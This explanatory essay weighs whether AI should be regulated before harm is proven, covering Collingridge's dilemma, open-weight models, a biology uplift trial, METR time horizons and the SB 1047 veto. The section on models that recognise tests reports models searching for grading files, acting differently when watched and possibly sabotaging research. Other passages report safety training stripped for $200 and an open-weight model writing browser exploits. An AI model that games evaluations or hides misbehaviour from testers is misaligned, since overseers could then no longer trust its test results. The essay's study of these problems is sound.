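# Regulating AI before harm is proven: the argument that waiting is too late, and the reply that law cannot stop a determined builder

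## What is the dispute over when to regulate AI?

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has shown that it does serious harm, or wait until the harm is clear. People who favour early rules argue that the most useful options will be gone by then. Others reply that laws work only where governments can enforce them, so someone, somewhere, will build a dangerous system anyway, and no law will then undo it. The dispute is older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from writing about cars, nuclear power and pollution.

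The dispute centres on general-purpose models, which write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Building one takes large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. Anyone can download, copy and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

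Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that US federal and state legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills over the last few years. They describe a debate that quickly splits between people who want to remove every barrier to development and people who put safety first. The first group cites the growth of the internet under the light rules of the 1990s, while the second cites two decades of lightly regulated social media.

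Lawyers classify rules by when they apply. An ex ante rule applies before harm, for example by requiring a company to test a model or hold a licence before releasing it. An ex post rule applies after harm, through liability to victims or through penalties. An AI liability statute passed tomorrow, years before any disaster, would still be an ex post rule, because nobody could invoke it until someone had suffered harm. Tort, contract and criminal law already cover AI companies in this way, although Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. As Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, courts mostly react to obvious wrongs, and legislators too often want evidence of harm before they act.

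### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic account of why timing is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, begins with what people need in order to avoid a technology's harmful effects. They must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. These two conditions seldom hold together, because a technology is easy to alter in its early years, when nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify altering it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

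Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today those problems are well known but very hard to fix. A British Royal Commission had looked into the dangers of motor cars in 1906, and according to Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI*, it worried most about the dust they threw up.

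Technologies get harder to control over time for two reasons. The first, which Collingridge called entrenchment, is that technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. The second is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to arrive late and be spread thinly across everyone, which gives the technology's defenders an advantage over its critics.

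The policy analyst Adam Thierer, in an essay quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, reads the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies pre-emptively, while they are young. Collingridge himself thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects would fail, so people should make decisions they can easily correct. He called a decision highly "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake and undo its effects quickly and at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists related advice that later writers have tended to neglect, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring those with low fixed costs. Collingridge also listed the signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its data centres, has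 at least the last two. By his test, selling access to a model through the developer's own servers is more corrigible than publishing its weights, because the developer can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, while nobody can undo publication.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody must decide how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody could foresee the pollution. If ignorance really were complete, there would be no reason to prefer a correctable option over any other. Croy concludes that the advice to prefer correctable options requires some ability to predict, and he softens it to a recommendation that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct.

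The risks of a new technology are seldom completely unknown. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that some can be familiar, because even a disruptive invention burns fuel or emits substances that chemists already understand. AI's risks are partly known. Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence on AI-generated media and on weaknesses in computer security, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

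### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

Collingridge wrote about the life of a single technology, whereas the pacing problem is that law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs. The book chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* describes technologies that develop faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, regulations become rigid and court cases move slowly. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

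One type of AI rule already risks becoming outdated. Some governance schemes decide what a developer must do about risk based on the amount of compute used to train its model. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by spending more compute while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only training compute may therefore miss part of what makes a model capable. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve from month to month, and a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

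The same source calls the resulting choice the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather. A government can act on weak evidence and risk a useless or even harmful rule, or it can wait for conclusive evidence and leave people exposed in the meantime. Evidence is scarce partly because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and results from tests before release do not reliably carry over to real use. Developers also keep secret much of what they know about their training data and the safety problems that arose during development.

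Collingridge did not really account for that second source of ignorance. He supposed that society learns about a technology by using it, and loses control over it in the process. If companies hold some of the missing knowledge today, a government could get it by requiring disclosure, without waiting for the technology to spread. Bengio and colleagues also warn that early action can entrench an ineffective measure. Laws can become hard to change too, so the advice to prefer correctable decisions also applies to legislators.

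### Precaution, and what counts as proof

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to what to do when the evidence is incomplete. It has a weak form and a strong form, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which *Collingridge dilemma* quotes. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This leaves open which measures to adopt, and the condition of cost-effectiveness lets opponents argue that a given measure is too expensive. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to build or release something, who must first show that it is safe.

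In 2025 several AI developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This voluntary step roughly matches the weak form of the precautionary principle. The strong form would have required the developers to hold the models back until they could show that the models would not give such help. Makers of systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Read strictly, the strong form would therefore halt the release of new frontier models for now. The old complaint that precaution only stops technological progress thus has much more force against the strong form than against the wording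 agreed at Rio.

Proof of harm can mean three things. The lowest level is a capability shown in tests. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. The middle level is an incident without large damage, such as a computer break-in where the intruders use AI tools but the owners catch them early. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The highest level is large damage, such as an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks.

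People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because they count different things as proof. Someone who accepts test results may think the danger of cyberattacks has already been proven, while someone who requires large damage is still waiting for proof. Test results can also mislead. A high score may overstate what a model can do in ordinary use, and some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. People also disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government should act.

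### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument for early rules, which may be called the lateness argument, runs as follows:

1. Proof that AI does large damage will come late, after the systems responsible are already in use.
2. While governments wait for that proof, their options for controlling AI shrink or grow more expensive.
3. The damage may be irreversible, in which case no later rule can make it good.

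Therefore governments should adopt some binding rules before such proof exists.

Premise 1 draws on the evidence dilemma and premise 2 on Collingridge. Premise 3 makes the argument urgent. Environmental regulation has usually lagged and then caught up. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up. The article counts this as a success, provided that nature can recover and nothing collapses suddenly or permanently in the meantime. Where harm is reversible, waiting costs money and causes suffering, but the problem can still be solved. Advocates of early rules fear that AI may leave no chance to fix the problem later. Their conclusion also assumes that early rules will do less damage than they prevent.

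The reply turns on the determined builder, meaning a state, company or group that will build a system despite a rule against it, because it is out of reach, hidden or willing to pay the penalty:

1. A rule binds only those builders whom some authority can find and compel.
2. One builder outside that circle is enough to bring a dangerous system into existence.
3. Once the system exists, law cannot undo the result.

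Therefore a law against building the system cannot, on its own, prevent the catastrophe.

The worry behind premise 1 is familiar from other industries. Carvão and colleagues point out that strict rules can lead firms to move to less regulated places, or to design around the rules in ways that keep the risk but make it harder to see. While the European Union was preparing its AI Act, Chesterman noted that no major jurisdiction had backed a ban on research into general AI, partly out of concern that a ban would just push the research elsewhere.

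Premise 2 distinguishes the feared AI catastrophe from ordinary pollution. An emissions limit makes the air much cleaner even if one factory in ten ignores it, but if one developer in ten ignores a ban and builds a system that escapes human control, the ban has at most delayed the catastrophe. The clearest example of premise 3 is an open-weight model, because a court can order the developer to stop distributing it but cannot retrieve the copies already released.

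These two arguments answer different questions, though people often set them against each other. The lateness argument is about when governments should regulate, and the determined-builder argument is about whether any rule can be enough. Someone can accept both and conclude that governments need early rules but that those rules will not suffice. Someone can also reject both, believing that AI's harms will become apparent early enough to act on and that governments can control the few companies able to cause them. Both arguments draw on the fear of an irreversible loss.

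The determined-builder argument also gives governments no reason to wait. A ban passed after a disaster is no easier to enforce abroad or against hidden projects than one passed before it, and by then the system already exists. If the argument is sound, it therefore counts against late bans at least as heavily as against early ones. Those who accept it have reason to look beyond domestic bans to agreements among states or defences against systems that others build. The case for holding off has to rest instead on the weakness of the evidence and the harm bad rules can do.

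## What becomes harder to regulate while governments wait for proof?

The lateness argument depends on its second premise, that governments have fewer options for controlling AI, or find them harder to use, the longer they wait. This could happen in four ways. Developers publish model weights that nobody can take back. People come to depend on AI systems. Evidence about a model arrives after newer models have overtaken it. A legislature may also need longer to pass a law than developers need to build a stronger model. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

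### Open-weight models

Once other people hold copies of a model's weights, its developer cannot monitor, update or switch off what they run. They may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. According to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), researchers have bypassed a model's safety training with a handful of hostile training examples, for as little as $200. Weights can also get out by accident, and CFG gives Meta's LLaMA model as an example.

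All this follows from how computer files work and needs little proof, but the capability of downloadable, or open-weight, models has to be measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how long ago the best closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Since January 2026, that lag has averaged four months. The gap in ability is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

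The lag between open-weight and closed models differs by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber attack and defence as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and calculates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index and the best closed model scored 60, so a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability.

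Even a model half a year behind can do damage. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A government that now judged this ability too dangerous for general use could try to restrict Z.ai's next model, but it could do nothing about the copies of GLM-5.3.

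The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but only for a short time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Suppose a developer's tests reveal a dangerous capability on the day it releases a closed model. If open-weight developers keep their recent pace, a government has about four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model. These figures are averages over general abilities and computer security, and the lag for another dangerous skill could be shorter or much longer. The lag would also grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing. Even so, this is the best-supported part of the argument that waiting is too late, because the loss of control is certain and several measurements put the lag at well under a year.

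### Economic and political dependence

Collingridge's idea of entrenchment predicts that restricting AI will become harder as more work comes to rely on it. Some of the most direct evidence of this reliance is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes asking the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents (AI programs that write and run code with little supervision) for three months. The median researcher would trade 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

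Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, and OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of AI anywhere. A hospital or a tax office might give up its AI tools far more easily. Still, the figures show how quickly a workplace can reorganise around a tool, and how much its staff might then resent a law that took it away.

Investors also have more to lose each year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, above $65 billion in August 2026. Three months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public in an offering worth about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. A rule that cost the company a tenth of that revenue would cost it more than $6.5 billion a year, so Anthropic could spend hundreds of millions of dollars opposing the rule and still save money if it won. This calculation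 shows only the size of the incentive, not how much AI companies spend on politics or whether that spending has blocked any law.

Dependence may limit governments less than these sums suggest, because people depend on AI in general more than on any one model. Cloutier and colleagues judge that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A customer who lost access to one model could often switch to another, so withdrawing a single dangerous model may cost the economy little, though withdrawing a whole class of models would cost far more.

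The other reason is that many rules do not threaten revenue much. A ban on a profitable product gives its maker a strong reason to fight, while a rule about testing or disclosure mostly takes staff time. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Entrenchment should therefore make late bans much harder to pass than late disclosure rules. That seems likely from how other industries behave, but the AI figures measure how much is at stake and do not show that the stakes have ruled out any particular option.

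### Evidence about last year's models

A good experiment on how people use AI takes months to run and months more to analyse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also be used to make a biological weapon.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that companies normally apply. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and did not tell them which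 materials to use. Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) represented the core of reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so the trial showed no significant benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

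The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

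The models tested in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, on 18 February 2026. Participants had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 partway through. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, Google had since released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 the day before the paper came out. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, about level with the 147 of o3, the highest-scoring model participants had at the start. The index measures general ability rather than biology, but if the trial had found a large danger, a model of roughly the same overall strength would already have been free to download.

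The companies had to decide about these models much earlier. Developers released models including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with extra safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, about nine months before Hong and colleagues' evidence on what it does for novices.

The result is also a problem for people who want to act on early signs of danger. Models had beaten experts on written biology tests, and specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the group with AI to finish the core tasks. If a government had banned the mid-2025 models because of those test scores, it would have acted against a danger for which the best later evidence offers little support. The trial therefore confirms that evidence comes late, but also shows why a government might want to wait for it.

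### Models that recognise a test

Faster trials would shorten that delay, but they would not help much with a model that can tell when someone is testing it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises a talk on this trend by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. A few models searched for the grading file during the test. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test and less when they induced it, so an ordinary test would make such a model look safer than it is.

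*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Capability tests check what a model can do when it tries. A November 2026 study, summarised in the *Notes* of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether models can tell the two kinds of test apart. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish them, often because an alignment test looked fake or its task looked like a trap.

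A model that can recognise what a test measures could show its full ability on tests of ability and behave well on tests of behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none. It added that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success, and it lists models' awareness of being tested among the problems it still has to work on. Waiting will produce more test results, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test.

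Some evidence exists but stays inside the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outside evaluators get into these companies only on the companies' terms. Some people therefore argue that governments need rules to get evidence at all.

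### How far models move while a law passes

METR's time horizon gives a rough way to measure how much AI changes while a legislature works on a law. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

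Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold during a 12-month legislative process, from 27 to 270 hours. During a 24-month process it would grow about a hundredfold, to 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time human work.

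This calculation shows what would happen if the trend continued, but it isn't evidence that the trend will continue. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days over the long run but only 89 days for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Period or estimate | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's long-run trend | about 4 times | about 13 times |
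| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 10 times | about 100 times |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | about 17 times | about 290 times |

A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as capable, let alone ten times as dangerous. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, lists common misreadings in a note for METR (2026). The horizon measures how hard a task is for humans, not how long an AI can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. A 50% success rate is far too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Kwa also cautions against guessing what a horizon of months or years would mean, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length involve working with others.

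The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

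The individual estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR has also struggled to write hard tasks quickly enough. It expanded its task set in January 2026, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the best models had nearly exhausted it by February. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours from that set were unreliable. The November estimate uses harder tasks.

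Critics object that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task and that none involves dealing with other agents, so the benchmark leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

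Records of real work support part of this criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses internal data from two AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter figure after an adjustment made in the essay. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 to 41 times longer. The essay also argues that the length of tasks models could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

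OpenAI's own figures at lower success rates show faster change. In March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Doing better on tasks twice as long implies at least one doubling in seven months, which is slower than a doubling every 3.6 months but in line with METR's long-run rate. Even at that rate, the models' time horizon would be roughly 13 times as long at the end of a two-year legislative process as at the start.

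There is therefore strong evidence that a law will apply to different models from the ones its drafters had in mind, but only weak evidence of how different they will be. How much this matters depends on how legislators write the law. A statute that lists today's dangerous abilities may be out of date when it takes effect. One that lets a regulator update the list, or that bases duties on test results, will stay current for longer.

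### Which options close, and which stay open

People widely used cars, medicines and aircraft before governments regulated them closely, and the late rules still made all three much safer. A government that waits therefore doesn't automatically lose its chance, but these products had features that helped regulators. Cars carry number plates, and because they wear out, rules for new cars eventually cover nearly every car on the road. Aircraft have to land where inspectors can reach them. A dangerous medicine runs out unless a factory makes more.

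An AI model that a company keeps on its own servers is in some ways easier to regulate than any of these, because a single order to change or withdraw it affects every user at once. Widespread use makes such an order more expensive and more unpopular, but it remains possible. Governments that wait can still impose duties on the next model, require disclosure, or make companies pay for later harm.

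Published weights have none of the features that made older products easier to regulate. Copies are not registered and never wear out. They do become outdated, and defenders may use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses that older ones can exploit. In the Firefox case, the browser's maker could protect people by getting fixes to them sooner, without anyone having to control the model. Developers can patch software within days or weeks, but protecting a society against a new virus takes longer, so losing control of weights is more serious for biology than for much of computer security.

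CFG argues that governments should act even earlier, before developers train a dangerous model, because someone could steal it or accidentally release it before anyone decides to deploy it. Once training ends, governments can no longer prevent the model from existing, but they can still order its developer to delete it as long as the developer holds every copy. If a copy escapes, governments permanently lose the ability to eliminate the model this way.

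Waiting also has some benefits. Legislators in 2026 know from Hong and colleagues that high scores on biology tests do not translate directly into laboratory skill, which they could only guess in 2025. If AI progress slows, which Bengio and colleagues treat as one of several possibilities up to 2030, research could catch up with the models and legislators could base rules on better evidence. If progress continues or accelerates, each finding will again concern models that developers have already replaced with better ones.

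The first option governments lose is keeping a dangerous capability out of general circulation, and they lose it when someone publishes the model's weights, whether or not anyone has yet suffered large damage. A government that waits for such damage may therefore find the capability already on thousands of private computers. A government that acts on test results may have four to seven months, and then only over developers within its reach. Because a major law typically takes years, it could use those months only if it already had the legal power to act when the test result came in.

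## What is the case for waiting until harm is shown?

For a government to have the power to act in time, legislators must write the law before they know what tests of AI will find, and people who favour waiting think legislators do this badly. They expect early rules to target the wrong risks, stay in force after their faults become clear, protect large companies from small competitors and delay useful inventions. Most would still have governments apply existing law to AI, but would ask for evidence before adding new restrictions.

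### The veto of SB 1047

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill the state legislature had passed on catastrophic harm from frontier models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required developers to have a way to switch those models off.

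Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people used a model, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for trivial tasks.

Epoch AI's finding about models that run on a home graphics card partly supports Newsom. But the danger of small models is a reason for the law to cover more of them, and it is as good a reason before a disaster as after one. Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He asked for a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

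His complaint about rigidity is also open to question. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. If that is right, much of the detail would have been in the companies' own policies, which they could revise more easily than a legislature can revise a statute.

### Rules aimed at the wrong risk

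*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), by the management scholars Bryan and Teodoridis, looks back at what early AI laws tried to prevent. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never used the terms "large language model" or "generative". Policymakers worried mainly about discrimination and surveillance. Illinois had required employers to get consent before using AI to judge job interviews, and New York's first AI rule required checks for bias in hiring software. By 2024 the main concern was general-purpose models, which none of these texts addressed.

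These laws were incomplete but not mistaken, because discrimination in hiring is a real harm whatever else AI does. The EU also added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act before adopting it in 2024. A rule that prevented safer models from being built would be worse than an incomplete one. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with what users intend. If so, a legal limit on model size could block models that would reduce the danger. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and they prefer liability for the rest. But liability works less well in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns.

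Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the same problem from inside a company with its own voluntary safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a fixed list of requirements for future models was very likely to go wrong. Requirements that turned out to matter little would take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks would not be on the list. He reports that Anthropic has seen this happen several times. He doesn't explain where the 95% comes from, so it is best read as an illustration. A company can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but a law is much harder to change.

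For this reason Anthropic at first supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence of danger to go further, above all in the hacking abilities of his company's Claude Mythos Preview. He now wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it could gain from them if smaller rivals found them harder to meet. His change of mind shows that someone can favour waiting for evidence without waiting for large damage. He also worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

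### Large companies and lost benefits

Compliance can cost a small company about as much as a large one. A testing programme that cost $5 million a year would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026, but half the income of a start-up that earns $10 million. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, therefore warns of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to their own advantage.

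SB 1047 avoided much of this burden by covering only the most expensive models, but Newsom objected to that limit. A law that also covered small, specialised models would have reached many small companies, so legislators can't fully satisfy both objections.

Rules may also delay inventions, and the people who would have benefited seldom find out. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, credits AI with cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that inventors capture only part of the value of a breakthrough, so companies already experiment less than is best for society, and that strict rules make this worse. The loss depends on the rule. A duty to test frontier models would hardly affect self-driving cars, but it could delay medical tools built on those models.

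### Evidence of marginal risk

Casado mainly wants regulators to determine AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems, before they create new rules for it. He cites two false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 much stronger models had been in use for years with little effect on security. People also predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example.

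Comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet is sensible. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk by including an internet-only group. Without that group, readers might have credited the model with every success in the AI group.

Most researchers use "marginal risk" to mean any risk that AI adds compared with existing tools such as search engines, but Casado uses it to mean a new class of risk that calls for a fundamentally different kind of policy. An AI tool that doubled the number of successful computer break-ins would carry a large marginal risk in the usual sense, but perhaps none in his, because break-ins are a familiar crime. His firm, a16z, later took a similar position in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. It argues that existing law should apply when people use AI to break it, and that any new law should fill a gap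 and define the marginal risk it addresses.

Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and should not drive the conversation. That is no reason to dismiss his argument, but his examples are dated. They concern models from 2024 and earlier, well before an open-weight model produced working attacks on Firefox. Measurements of marginal risk also go out of date as new models appear.

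### Risk estimates without a foundation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a case for waiting that does not depend on AI being safe. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which took time to spread through the economy and did serious harm as they did. They call catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

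Waiting made sense in the case of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements soon all but ruled out an impact, years before it could have happened. Nobody can guarantee that research on AI will give an answer that far ahead of any harm.

Advocates of strict rules often cite estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody has a sound way to make such estimates. An insurer can predict car accidents from thousands of earlier ones, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can partly work out the risk from asteroids using physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which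 varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Scoring rules barely penalise this exaggeration because it affects only forecasts of very unlikely events, which almost never happen. Under one common rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

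Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such probability estimates, because it could not justify the restriction to reasonable people who reject them. This is a serious objection to any policy that depends on a specific probability, but it does not show that the risk is small. The weak form of the precautionary principle also doesn't require a precise figure, only a credible threat and a measure whose benefits justify its burdens. And the lack of past cases is an equally good reason to doubt their own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger.

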